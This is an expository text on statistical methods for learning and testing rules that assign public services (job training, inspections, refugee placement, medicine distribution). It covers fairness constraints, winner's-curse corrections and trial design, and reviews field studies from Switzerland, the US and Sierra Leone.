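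Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, remove the influence as well. They first adjust the characteristics the rule may use so that they no longer depend on the protected one, for example by giving earnings the same distribution for both sexes while keeping the order within each sex. They then learn a short decision tree on the adjusted data and translate its cut-offs back into the original units. A single cut-off on adjusted earnings might become \$15,000 for women and \$23,000 for men, with 40% of each sex below it. Applying the rule requires knowing each person's sex, so a body that the law forbids to use sex at all could not apply it.

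The approach aims at **action fairness**, where each group has the same chance of getting the treatment. **Value fairness** concerns the groups' outcomes after treatment. The two can conflict. Suppose everyone in group A is over 50 and everyone in group B is under 50. Equal chances would give each group 50 places and produce 12.5 extra jobs. Narrowing the employment gap as far as possible would mean giving all 100 places to group A, for 5 extra jobs. Maximising jobs would mean giving all the places to group B, which would widen the gap from 20 points to 40.

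Action fairness can also leave both groups worse off. In an example that Bearth and colleagues use, women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. If both sexes must have the same chance of each course, some women and some men end up on the course that helps them less. Viviano and Bradic propose an alternative that first discards every rule that could be changed to help one group without hurting another, then picks the least unfair of the rest. Bearth and colleagues, by contrast, accept leaving some groups worse off if the decision-maker wants equal access.

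On Swiss records of unemployed people, the fairness condition lowered average employment chances only slightly compared with an unconstrained tree. Individual chances changed more, with some people gaining and others losing, mostly within the groups with weaker ties to the labour market. The average loss could be much larger where effects differ more between protected groups than they did in these data.

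### Need as a claim of justice

An agency may serve the neediest first because it thinks they have a stronger claim to help, even if others would benefit more. Hospitals can make the same judgement when they treat the sickest patients before those most likely to recover. Estimates of treatment effects cannot show that this judgement is wrong.

One argument for including need in the objective comes from the Kenyan data. Households headed by widows, and those with few adults of working age, gained less from the grant. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that groups who face discrimination may be less able to make use of help in general, so targeting by impact could deepen existing inequalities. If a widow gains less because lenders turn her away, ranking by impact also makes her less likely to receive the grant. Her measured gain may also leave out much of what matters to her, such as not having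 to ask relatives for food.

The argument is strongest for cash, which people can spend on whatever they lack, and weaker for a training course. A place raises the chance of work for someone in group A by 5 points, so 95 of every hundred people in the group who take the course get no job from it. If their claim is to real help, a different service might meet it better, and the training places could go to group B. Haushofer and colleagues make a similar point about combining programmes, where one could go to the people who gain most from it while another removes the obstacles that hold back the poorest.

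A body that ranks people by need still has to estimate effects, both to avoid treating people whom the treatment harms and to know how much benefit it gives up by ranking this way. In the job centre example, giving the 100 places to group A results in 15 fewer jobs.

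## Testing a learned rule before using it

Whatever objective the job centre chooses, it will pick the rule that scored best on it, and the best score is usually partly luck. Suppose the centre compares 20 rules in 20 separate trials. Each rule truly raises the share of people in work by 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 20 independent normal estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the winning rule will appear, on average, to add almost 24 points. Economists call this overestimate the **winner's curse**. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winning estimate contains the true 5 points only 60% of the time, because it misses whenever any of the 20 estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

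Choosing the rule with the highest estimated value biases that estimate upward. If the rules are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the bias is 0.56 standard errors with 2 rules, 1.54 with 10 and 2.25 with 50. Rules learned from one experiment usually treat many of the same people, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. With 20 rules, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of estimates halves the bias from 1.87 to 0.93 standard errors. The bias nearly vanishes when one rule is far better than the rest, because luck then hardly affects the choice.

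In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations modelled on the results of JOBSTART, a 1980s American experiment that offered training and help finding work to high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The estimate for the site that looked best was too high nearly 90% of the time. The median error was almost \$2,000 in earnings over two years, and the usual 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

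*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes an inflated estimate from a bad choice of rule. Suppose the best rule would add 12 jobs, but the centre picks one that would add 9 and estimates that it will add 14. The estimate is 5 jobs above what the chosen rule would add and 2 above what the best rule would add. The difference, 3 jobs, is the regret. Correcting the estimate improves the centre's forecast, but the regret stays the same unless the centre changes its rule.

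### Scoring the rule on people it has not seen

The simplest protection is to test the rule on people who played no part in choosing it.

1. Set aside a random part of the data, say a third, before trying any rule.
2. Learn the rule on the rest. This includes choosing the characteristics and the policy class. Then fix the rule.
3. Give each of the $m$ people in the test set a doubly robust score $\hat\Gamma_i$, using models fitted on other people, and subtract the cost of treatment.
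4. Describe each alternative by $a(x)$, the chance that it would treat someone with characteristics $x$.
5. Estimate the rule's lead over each alternative as

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\pi(X_i) - a(X_i)\big)\,\hat\Gamma_i .$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of the $m$ terms divided by $\sqrt{m}$. The value of $a(x)$ is 0 for treating nobody, 1 for treating everyone and, for a lottery, the share of people who get a place. For current practice, it is the chance that caseworkers would treat a person with characteristics $x$, which in old files is the assignment probability. An experiment replaces the caseworkers' choices with a coin toss, so the centre should ask them, before the toss, to record whom they would have chosen.

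Suppose the learned rule gives the course to groups B and C, which uses 200 places per 400 people. The test set has 400 people, and in each group 50 were on the course and 50 were not.

| Alternative | People treated | Extra jobs it produces | Rule's true lead, in jobs | Standard error of the estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 32 | 13.8 |
| Treat everyone | 400 | 35 | −3 | 10.5 |
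| Caseworkers' past practice | 200 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Lottery for 200 places | 200 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 8.6 |

A report that compared the rule only with treating nobody would show a gain of 32 jobs but omit that treating everyone produces 3 more jobs than the rule, using twice as many places. The rule's lead over the lottery measures how well it chooses people, and its lead over the caseworkers is what the centre would gain by switching. With this test set, only the lead over treating nobody is more than two standard errors above zero.

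The analyst should estimate each lead directly, as the formula does. Estimating each rule's gain separately and treating the errors as unrelated would raise the standard error in the second row from 10.5 to 22 jobs, because it would ignore the noise the two rules share from everyone they both treat.

When data are scarce, the analyst can instead split the sample into ten parts, fit a rule on nine and test it on the tenth, rotating through all ten, as Athey and Wager did in California. This uses everyone's data, but it tests ten slightly different rules, and the centre may adopt none of them. A held-out sample tests the actual rule, but only once, because adjusting the rule after seeing the result turns the test set into training data.

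### When the number of places is not yet fixed

A centre that does not know its budget needs to test a ranking instead of a rule. The **Qini curve** plots, for each number of places, how much larger the gain is when the places go to the top of the ranking than when a lottery assigns them. In the job centre example, ranking the groups by treatment effect gives the order B, C, A, D, and ranking them by risk gives A, B, C, D.

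| Places | Extra jobs from a lottery | Lead of the effect ranking | Lead of the risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.75 | +11.25 | −3.75 |
| 200 | 17.5 | +14.5 | +7.5 |
| 300 | 26.25 | +10.75 | +10.75 |
| 400 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

With 300 places, the same people get places under either ranking, so it doesn't matter which one the centre uses, but with 100 places the risk ranking is worse than a lottery.

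Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, place the Qini curve in a larger family. Let $\text{TOC}(u)$ be the average effect among the top share $u$ of the ranking minus the average effect among everyone. A **rank-weighted average treatment effect**, or RATE, summarises this quantity over all budgets:

$$\text{RATE} = \int_0^1 \alpha(u)\,\text{TOC}(u)\,du .$$

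With $\alpha(u) = u$ this is the Qini coefficient, the average height of the Qini curve. With $\alpha(u) = 1$ it is the **AUTOC**, which gives much more weight to the people at the very top, because they belong to the top share at every budget. In the example, the Qini coefficient is 2.3 points for the effect ranking, or an average of 9.1 more jobs per 400 people than a lottery, and 0.9 points for the risk ranking, or 3.6 more jobs. The AUTOC is 6.7 points for the effect ranking and 0.6 for the risk ranking. A body that expects very few places should therefore rely more on the AUTOC, and one that could end up with any number should use the Qini coefficient. A body that knows it will have between 100 and 150 places should read that part of the curve instead.

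Analysts can also use either measure to test whether a ranking works at all. They compute the doubly robust scores on test data, then repeatedly draw a random half of the test set and recompute the measure. The spread of the results gives its standard error. An estimate close to zero can mean that everyone benefits equally or that the ranking puts the wrong people first. In simulations with 400 people, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the Qini coefficient was better at detecting differences when effects varied across most of the population, and the AUTOC was better when only about a tenth of people benefited. On real data, they found no significant evidence of varying effects in two trials of blood-pressure treatment, but clear evidence in a large advertising trial.

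### Correcting the winner's estimate on the same data

Holding data back for testing makes the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, using only half the data to choose a site lowered the true effect of the chosen site by \$514 on average, more than a quarter of the effect achieved by choosing with all the data. Andrews and colleagues therefore use all the data to choose, then correct the estimated effect of the chosen option.

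Suppose two rules have independent estimated gains, each with a standard error of 5 points. The winner's estimate is 14 points and the other rule's is 10. The winner had to score above 10 to win, so its estimate comes from a normal distribution cut off below 10. The **conditional** correction estimates the winner's true gain as the value that would make 14 the median of this truncated distribution, which is 11.5 points.

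| Estimate for the losing rule | Conditional estimate for the winner | Hybrid estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 13 | −2.5 | 1.1 |

When the leading options have similar estimated gains, the conditional estimate can fall a long way, even below zero, and its confidence interval becomes very wide. Andrews and colleagues recommend the **hybrid** correction in most cases. It first builds a very cautious interval that allows for every option that might have been selected, then applies the conditional method only to true gains inside that interval.

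A conditional 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of the samples in which this particular rule wins, while a hybrid interval does so in 95% of all samples, whichever rule wins. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) argues for conditional coverage, since a government wants accurate information about the programme it has chosen, but concedes that this can leave almost no statistical power. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss of precision when they picked neighbourhoods in 50 American areas for families with housing vouchers. The conventional estimate was that children who grow up in the chosen neighbourhoods end up 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution, compared with 10.27 for the hybrid estimate and 8.19 for the conditional one. The conventional intervals were 1.13 points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46.

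These corrections start from a finite list of options, so they are better suited to a centre comparing a dozen rules than to one searching through every possible tree. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was always best. The uncorrected estimate does best when the options differ greatly, and estimates from separate data do best when the options are nearly equal. They also warn that removing bias adds noise, so a corrected estimate may be too noisy to show whether a new rule beats an established one.

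### Choosing a rule that will pass the test

An analyst can also prepare for the test while choosing the rule. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) proposes choosing the rule with the highest lower confidence bound on welfare and reporting that bound with the rule. The method first drops candidates that are clearly worse, because a shorter list needs a smaller margin for chance. In the paper's examples, the margin is 2.0 standard errors when two candidates remain and 1.7 when only one does.

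Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, look for rules with the best combinations of expected gain and expected z-score (the estimated gain divided by its standard error). Each rule changes people's probabilities of treatment from those in the existing data. Halving every change would halve both the gain and its standard error, so the z-score would stay the same. To raise the z-score, a rule must make larger changes for people whose expected gain is large compared with the noise in their outcomes.

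Suppose the job centre's data come from a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss. Treating everyone in groups A, B and C, and no one else, gains 19.5 jobs over the coin toss, with an expected z-score of about 2.3. Treating everyone in B, 78% of C, 76% of A and 43% of D raises the expected z-score to about 2.5 but lowers the gain to about 15 jobs.

Bastani and colleagues tested a new method on data from an experiment that sent 22 different text messages about flu vaccination to customers of an American pharmacy chain. A model trained on 474,667 people predicted that choosing the best message for each person would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the 203,429 people in the test set, the gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The new method achieved a similar gain that was significant at the 95% level, by choosing at random between messages for about half of the people.

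This helps a body whose ministry will approve only statistically significant improvements. A body that can act on a positive estimate has less reason to give up jobs for a higher z-score, and may struggle to explain why two identical applicants got different answers.

### Limiting the number of people harmed

A rule with a positive average gain can still leave some people worse off. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit how often this happens for yes-or-no outcomes. Their rule $\hat\pi$ satisfies

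$$\Pr\big(\hat\pi(X) = 1,\; Y(1) = 0,\; Y(0) = 1\big) \le h .$$

At the job centre, the chance that a new applicant goes on the course and misses a job they would otherwise have found is therefore at most $h$. With $h = 5\%$, the expected number of such people among 400 applicants is at most 20.

Nobody can observe this harm, because it depends on both of a person's potential outcomes. But a harmed person would fail with the course and succeed without it, so the share harmed cannot exceed either the share who fail with the course or the share who succeed without it. In group B these shares are 50% and 30%, so at most 30% can be harmed. The limits are 10% in A and 38% in C. With unlimited data, the best rule treats people in order of treatment effect per unit of possible harm, starting with B, then A, then C, until the harm allowance runs out.

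| Limit on harm | People treated per 400 | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67, all from B | 13 |
| 10% | 200, from A and B | 25 |
| 19.5% or more | 300, from A, B and C | 37 |

If the course harms nobody in group C, a centre with a 10% limit gives up 12 jobs without preventing any harm, and it could not discover this from any amount of data.

The method sets aside a calibration group and marks the people in it who might be harm cases. These are either treated people with a bad outcome or untreated people with a good one, and for each kind of person the method uses whichever mark gives the lower estimated limit on harm. It then counts the marked people who rank at least as high as the new applicant. The applicant gets the treatment if their estimated effect is positive and (count + 1) / (calibration group size + 1) is at most $h$. With 199 people in the calibration group and $h = 0.05$,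 at most nine marked people can rank at least as high as the applicant.

In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the models behind the ranking are wrong. It holds on average over possible samples and applicants, and only for people from the same population as the experiment. It doesn't protect any particular person, and all the harm could fall on one group unless the analyst calibrates separately for that group. With ordinary records, the guarantee holds only in large samples, and it requires unconfoundedness and a good model of either the outcomes or the past decisions.

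Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which an AI chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. In the test set of 667 people, the estimated success rate was 27.4% if everyone was treated and 10.0% if nobody was. Treating everyone would possibly harm 3.9% of people. When possible harm was limited to 2.5%, the method treated 605 people and the success rate was 25.4%. Leaving out the other 62 people meant about 13 fewer successes and possible harm to about 10 fewer people. The 13 already accounts for any harm avoided, but it is small compared with the statistical error.

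### A trial of the rule itself

All these tests reuse old data, so they cannot detect what changes when a rule or programme goes into use. The best JOBSTART site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than \$6,500 over two years. Correcting for the winner's curse changed this estimate by at most \$3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. But when 12 other sites tried to copy the programme, participants earned \$1,135 less than the control group over two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the gap between the two studies, although they had to infer some of the standard errors. They suggest that San Jose had advantages the other sites could not reproduce, such as close links with local employers.

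The strongest test is a new trial that randomises people between the learned rule and current practice, in which a caseworker decides. When the rule and the caseworker would choose the same treatment for a person, that person gets it in either arm, so their outcome adds noise but no information about which is better.

Suppose the job centre compares the rule that treats B and C with its caseworkers, who send 80% of A, 60% of B, 40% of C and 20% of D on the course. They disagree about 200 people in every 400: 80 from A, 40 from B, 60 from C and 20 from D. The rule gains 11.6 jobs, which is 2.9 points across all 400 people but 5.8 points among those 200. To detect a difference $d$ between two equal arms with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each arm is about

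$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\big)}{d^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares in work under the rule and under current practice.

| Who enters the comparison | Share in work, current practice | Share in work, rule | People needed in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47.6% | 50.5% | about 9,300 |
| Only people on whom the two disagree | 34.8% | 40.6% | about 2,200 |

The centre would have to interview about 4,400 people to find 2,200 disagreements, less than half the number it would need if it compared everyone. If the rule and the caseworker disagreed about only a tenth of people, the centre would need about a tenth as many interviews as it would to compare everyone. The caseworker must record a decision for every applicant before learning which arm the person is in, because otherwise nobody can tell which applicants the two methods disagree about. Both methods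 use the same number of places here, so the effect of extra courses can't be mistaken for better targeting.

The calculation assumes that staff follow the rule. If they follow it in only half of the cases where they disagree with it, the measured gain halves, and the trial needs almost 9,000 people on whom staff and the rule disagree.

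## What happened when public services tried these methods

Few public services have run a trial of a learned rule. Most published gains come from simulated reassignment, where analysts use old records to estimate how people would have fared under the rule. These simulations assume that staff follow the rule, and in two field trials the results depended on whether they did. Swiss caseworkers ignored statistical recommendations, so job seekers went to the same programmes as before. Health planners in Sierra Leone mostly accepted a new system's proposed allocations, and patients received more medicine.

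### Reassigning job seekers on paper

Mascolo and colleagues studied people who became unemployed in Switzerland between January 2014 and June 2015, analysing 113,329 citizens and permanent residents separately from 34,229 temporary residents. Within six months, caseworkers had sent just over half of them to one of four programmes: a basic course, a training course, unpaid work outside the regular job market, or a temporary wage subsidy. The subsidy tops up the pay of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their unemployment benefit.

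The researchers used a variant of the causal forest to estimate each programme's effect on each person. They then searched for decision trees that assign programmes using seven characteristics, such as education, origin and past earnings, and tested the trees on people whose data they had not used to fit them. The table gives the average number of months in work during the third year after the programme began.

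| How people get their programme | Permanent residents | Temporary residents |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with the actual number of places | 9.02 | 7.99 |
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 9.04 | 7.99 |
| Tree with up to three questions, actual number of places | 9.07 | 7.95 |
| Highest estimated outcome, actual number of places | 9.15 | 8.08 |
| Highest estimated outcome, unlimited places | 9.52 | 8.59 |

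The caseworkers did about as well as a lottery. With the actual number of places, assigning people by the tree increased work by less than a day for permanent residents and reduced it by about a day for temporary residents. Giving each person the programme with the best estimated outcome, without requiring a simple rule, added about three days.

The tree achieved the same employment as the caseworkers with far fewer programme places. It did not have to fill every place, and it left 67% of permanent residents without a programme, compared with 43% under the caseworkers. It also assigned nobody to a basic course, the programme that did harm. The simulation does not count the cost of the programmes, so its results do not include the savings.

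With unlimited places, the best assignment gives nearly everyone the wage subsidy and adds about half a month of work in the third year, the only year counted. But over all three years, the subsidy gave permanent residents only 0.27 more months of work than no programme and lowered their earnings by about 3,900 francs.

A caseworker also cannot hand out a subsidised job, because the job seeker first has to find an employer. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, left such subsidies out of an earlier Swiss recommendation system largely for this reason. People who find a temporary job may have had better prospects all along, which would inflate the subsidy's estimated effect. Mascolo and colleagues checked for this by estimating the programmes' "effect" on an earlier spell of unemployment, before anyone had joined them. The estimate for the subsidy was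 close to zero, which suggests that lasting differences between people cause little bias, but this check cannot detect bias from a job offer that turned up during the later spell.

The simulated gains in Flanders were much larger, even with a shallow tree. Cockx and colleagues found up to 20% more time in employment. Differences between the programmes may explain part of the gap. Vocational training in Flanders had positive effects, especially for recent immigrants who spoke little of the local language, while most of the Swiss programmes did nothing for the average permanent resident. Reassigning people among programmes that do not work can gain very little. Neither study reassigned any real job seekers.

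### Recommendations that caseworkers ignored

Switzerland had already tried giving caseworkers such estimates. In 2005 the government ran a pilot in 21 employment offices, after earlier studies had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random assignment would. Behncke and colleagues built a system from the records of 460,442 people who had registered as job seekers between 2001 and 2003. It predicted how many months of the next year each job seeker would spend in stable employment under six to eight options, including no programme for now. One job seeker's predictions were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red.

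This was a plug-in rule presented as advice. The researchers randomised caseworkers instead of job seekers, because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might apply what they learned to other clients. The 146 caseworkers given access had an hour's introduction, could look up predictions online, and could still choose any programme. The other 137 had no access.

The caseworkers opened the system's predictions for only 37% of their job seekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. The table leaves out Geneva, one of the five regions, because its two offices almost completely ignored the project.

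| Within 90 days, the job seeker got | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the highest prediction | 12% | 12% |
| Any of the statistically best options | 29% | 29% |

The researchers filled in the last column by also computing predictions for the clients of caseworkers without access. The system's recommendations differed clearly from those caseworkers' choices, so the result does not mean that caseworkers already agreed with the system. The researchers also estimated the effect of opening a prediction, using the lottery among caseworkers as an instrument, and found no consistent effect on the choice of programme.

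Because the programmes did not change, the pilot could not establish whether the recommendations were good. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that a national version of the system would take away their freedom to decide. They propose paying caseworkers to comply during a pilot. This would help measure the quality of the recommendations, but would not show how staff would treat them once the payments stopped.

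Some of the disagreement may have been about aims. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation, 35% chose lasting employment and 25% a quick return to work. The law gives most weight to a quick return and none to personal well-being. The system predicted months in stable employment, so a caseworker who wanted to help a client regain confidence had little reason to follow it.

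### Rules that leave staff no choice

Systems that advised staff also failed in North America. Behncke and colleagues describe a Canadian one, developed from 1994 to 1999, that would have left staff full discretion. The government never used it in the field and deleted its database in 2002, mainly because of worries about data security and resistance from caseworkers, who thought it threatened their jobs. The US state of Georgia tested a similar system in two career centres and dropped it soon afterwards.

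An American system that leaves staff little choice has lasted much longer. Since 1994, states have ranked new claimants of unemployment insurance by the predicted chance that they will use up their benefits. They refer claimants to re-employment services automatically, starting with those at highest risk, until the places run out. In a randomised experiment in Kentucky, the system shortened the time people drew benefits by 2.2 weeks. An analysis of state records elsewhere found a reduction of at most half a week.

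The Kentucky result measures the effect of a referral, not whether people at high risk gain more from one than others do. Earlier research cited by Behncke and colleagues found that the risk of long unemployment was not closely related to the size of the gain. A pilot in Michigan came closer to testing the allocation by comparing targeted with random referral of welfare recipients. Its evaluation suggested that targeting raised employment at a reasonable cost.

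### Uniforms or plain clothes on Swiss buses

Public bodies also learn rules for inspections. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, asked when ticket inspectors should wear uniforms, using 178,686 inspections by the Swiss bus operator PostAuto in 2025. They grouped the inspections by bus line, month, time of day and type, which gave 19,882 plain-clothes observations and 1,466 uniformed ones. They added characteristics of the places each line serves, such as population and the number of residents with travelcards.

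The outcome was the number of fare dodgers caught per hour. After adjusting for the recorded characteristics with a causal forest, the researchers estimated that uniformed inspectors caught 0.156 fewer per hour than plain-clothes inspectors, a difference of about a quarter of the average of 0.6. They then used doubly robust scores to fit a policy tree of depth two.

| Share of foreign residents along the line | Second question | Recommendation |
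|---|---|---|
| 14.3% or less | Population of 5,033 or less | Plain clothes |
| 14.3% or less | Population above 5,033 | Uniform |
| More than 14.3% | 50.4 inspection hours or fewer last month | Plain clothes |
| More than 14.3% | More than 50.4 inspection hours last month | Uniform |

The tree recommends plain clothes in 91.8% of cases. PostAuto already used them in about 93%, so following the tree would mostly change where uniforms appear rather than how often.

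The evidence for moving the uniforms is weak. Wallimann and colleagues sorted the observations into five groups by estimated effect, and uniformed inspections did no better than plain-clothes ones in any group. In the group most favourable to uniforms, the two were about equal. The winner's curse is also a risk, because few of the observations come from uniformed inspections. If uniforms were as common in the tree's two "uniform" branches as elsewhere, those branches would together contain only about 120 uniformed observations. PostAuto would need to know how many more fare dodgers it would catch by following the tree than by using plain clothes everywhere, but the main text does not include that estimate.

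The choice of outcome matters even more. If a passenger sees a uniformed inspector and quickly buys a ticket, fewer people are caught but the company gains a fare. Wallimann and colleagues found that inspectors with and without uniforms check about as many passengers per hour, which supports the idea that uniformed inspectors catch fewer people because they deter more fare evasion. A company that wants people to pay could reasonably use the same estimates to favour uniforms.

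The tree's first split, on the share of foreign residents, would also be hard to defend in public. Wallimann and colleagues warn that this share may stand in for income or other social differences, but that explanation would probably not satisfy a passenger on a line with covert inspections.

### Placing refugees and housing homeless people

Every refugee is placed somewhere, so the whole gain comes from matching people to places. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) used records from the United States and Switzerland to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location. They then used a plug-in rule, choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment within each location's capacity. In simulations, employment was roughly 40 to 70% higher than under the actual assignments.

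These gains are far larger than those for Swiss job seekers. One likely reason is that the authorities had not been trying to match refugees to local jobs, so there was more to gain. The simulation also assumes that a refugee's chances in a town stay the same when the algorithm sends many similar people there. If those refugees compete for the same jobs, the real gain would be smaller.

In homeless services, people and housing arrive at different times. Tang, Koçyiğit, Vayanos and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem with administrative records from Los Angeles in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources from Data Collected in Deployment*. They estimate how much each kind of housing would benefit each person, then subtract an amount that reflects how scarce that kind is. Each person joins the waiting list for the option with the highest result,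 and housing goes to whoever has waited longest on its list.

On the historical records, this would have raised the rate at which people left homelessness by an estimated 1.9%. Requiring equal treatment or equal outcomes by race would have reduced that gain only slightly. Like the refugee study, this one did not change where anyone lived.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

The clearest field test of a system that trains its predictions to improve the resulting decisions comes from Sierra Leone. Since 2010 the country has provided free care and medicines for pregnant women and children under five. The government's medical supplies agency distributes the medicines, most of them donated, once a quarter. Some clinics run out while others have more than they can use, and officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unmet. The agency calculated each facility's share with an Excel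 tool based on average use over the previous three months, which didn't account for seasonal illnesses such as malaria.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe the system that replaced it. For each product, it predicts demand at every facility and divides the national stock to minimise expected unmet demand:

$$\min_{a}\ \sum_n E\big[\max\{D_n - s_n - a_n,\, 0\}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_n \ge 0,\ \ \sum_n a_n \le b .$$

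Here $D_n$ is demand at facility $n$, $s_n$ the stock it already has, $a_n$ the amount the agency sends and $b$ the amount available.

Sending medicine to a clinic does not change how many patients need it, so a good forecast of demand is enough, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' umbrella example. The problem also suits smart predict-then-optimise, because once demand is known, the unmet demand under any allocation can be calculated by subtraction. But the records cover only what a clinic handed out, which equals demand only if the clinic did not run out. The researchers therefore trained the model only on months without a shortage.

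Each combination of facility and product had at most 37 monthly observations, too few for a separate forecast. Chung and colleagues therefore trained one random forest on all facilities together, so that a clinic with few records benefits from patterns elsewhere. They also added artificial observations based on the number of women and children living near each facility. These pull the forecasts for clinics with poor records towards a simple estimate based on population. Such clinics are often in poorer areas.

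The decision-focused part then takes three steps.

1. Fit an ordinary forecasting model and use it to divide the stock.
2. Find the facilities that this allocation would probably leave short.
3. Fit the model again, giving more weight to errors at those facilities.

Predicting a demand of 150 boxes for a clinic that needs 100 does no harm if the clinic already has 300, but if it has none, the error takes 50 boxes from clinics that could have used them. The weights on the observations come from a first-order approximation of the decision loss. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approximation. The approach works with any method that accepts weighted observations, so it needs no special software.

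Before using the system, the researchers tested it on historical data, assuming a small stock of each product.

| Alternative | Reduction in unmet demand from using the full system instead |
|---|---|
| Same system without decision-focused weights | 5% |
| Stock shared out by the number of women and children | 27% |
| Three-month average, then optimisation | 88% |
| Existing Excel tool | 98% |

Decision-focused training made only a small difference. If the figures are right, sharing out the stock by population, which needs no machine learning, would have removed about 97% of the unmet demand left by the Excel tool. The test probably exaggerates how much demand the Excel tool left unmet. If 42% of demand really went unmet and the new system removed 98% of that, consumption would have risen by about 70%, but the increase in the field was much smaller.

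### The field trial

In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in 5 of its 16 districts, which it chose by a randomised schedule. It set the amounts for the other 11 districts first, using the old method, so that the new system could not divert stock from them. Clinics have no record of the patients they turn away, so the researchers measured consumption instead of unmet demand. Higher consumption means less unmet demand, provided that staff do not give medicine to people who don't need it.

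The researchers compared 312 facilities in the five districts with a weighted average of 746 facilities elsewhere, choosing the weights so that the two groups had followed similar trends before the trial. By this comparison, consumption of the allocated products was 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. Comparing facilities near district borders gave 21%, and comparing the allocated products with products that the system did not allocate gave 18%.

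The 19% estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, but that standard error treats facilities as the units, while the schedule assigned whole districts. Anything else that happened in one of the five districts that quarter could have affected all its clinics, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The other comparisons gave similar results, which makes a chance finding less likely.

Hospitals and larger health centres gained the most, at 36%. Small health posts gained an estimated 10%, which could be due to chance. Some of them may lack the staff to use extra supplies, and the researchers found one post closed for two days in a row. Facilities that had run out of stock in the past gained 32%, so the benefit was not limited to those that were already well supplied.

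The trial compared the whole system with the old method, so it cannot show how much decision-focused training contributed. The historical test suggests the training accounted for a small part of the gain. If the system without the special weights had left 42% of demand unmet, a 5% reduction in the shortfall would raise consumption by less than 4%. Most of the 19% increase probably came from better forecasts and using optimisation to divide the stock.

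The government extended the system to all public health facilities starting in the third quarter of 2023. It now owns the software, which costs \$30 a month to host and serves an estimated 2 million women and children.

### Why staff followed one system and not the other

Planners in Sierra Leone could override the system, as Swiss caseworkers could, but they rarely did. Chung and colleagues scored how closely the actual allocations matched the recommendations, from 0 to 1. The five districts scored between 0.89 and 1, and one followed the recommendations exactly.

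The effort needed to follow the advice may explain much of the difference. Swiss caseworkers had to log in and look up a prediction, whereas the system in Sierra Leone gave planners a draft allocation in the same format as the Excel tool, and the draft stood unless they changed it. The Sierra Leone system also replaced a calculation that district pharmacists already distrusted and often corrected by hand, while the Swiss system offered a second opinion on what caseworkers saw as their own professional judgement. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that effort explains the difference, but a public body could test this cheaply by randomising whether the recommendation appears as the default.

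Overrides can be useful when staff have information that is missing from the data. In Sierra Leone, planners changed allocations because records were out of date or they wanted a larger reserve of some product. The trial cannot show whether these changes helped, because it randomised the system and not the overrides. Chung and colleagues report a 37% gain among those who complied, nearly double the main estimate, but the percentages differ because the researchers converted them in different ways. The underlying effect is almost the same in both analyses (0.115 and 0.116 standard deviations).

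The room for discretion shown in the table depends partly on how a public body introduces a method, because that body can make any rule binding or optional.

| | Risk scores | Plug-in rules | EWM and policy trees | Decision-focused learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Past outcomes, ideally of untreated people | Outcomes with and without treatment, from a trial or from records with good overlap | The same as for plug-in rules, plus a written objective | Records that show how every decision would have turned out, or a large trial |
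| **Adding constraints** | Easy for a limit on places; the score cannot weigh benefits against costs | Easy, since staff can work further down the list when the budget grows | Possible during the search, but a new limit may require a new search | Built into the training |
| **Explaining the rule** | Easy, though people may mistake high risk for high benefit | Hard if the model is flexible, but each person's estimated gain is easy to read | Easiest, as a short tree fits on a card | Hard, and the predictions may not be on a meaningful scale |
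| **Room for staff discretion** | Wide, because the score does not say which treatment would help | Wide, because staff can compare the estimates for each option | Narrow, because the rule gives only a decision | Moderate, because staff can edit the proposed allocation |
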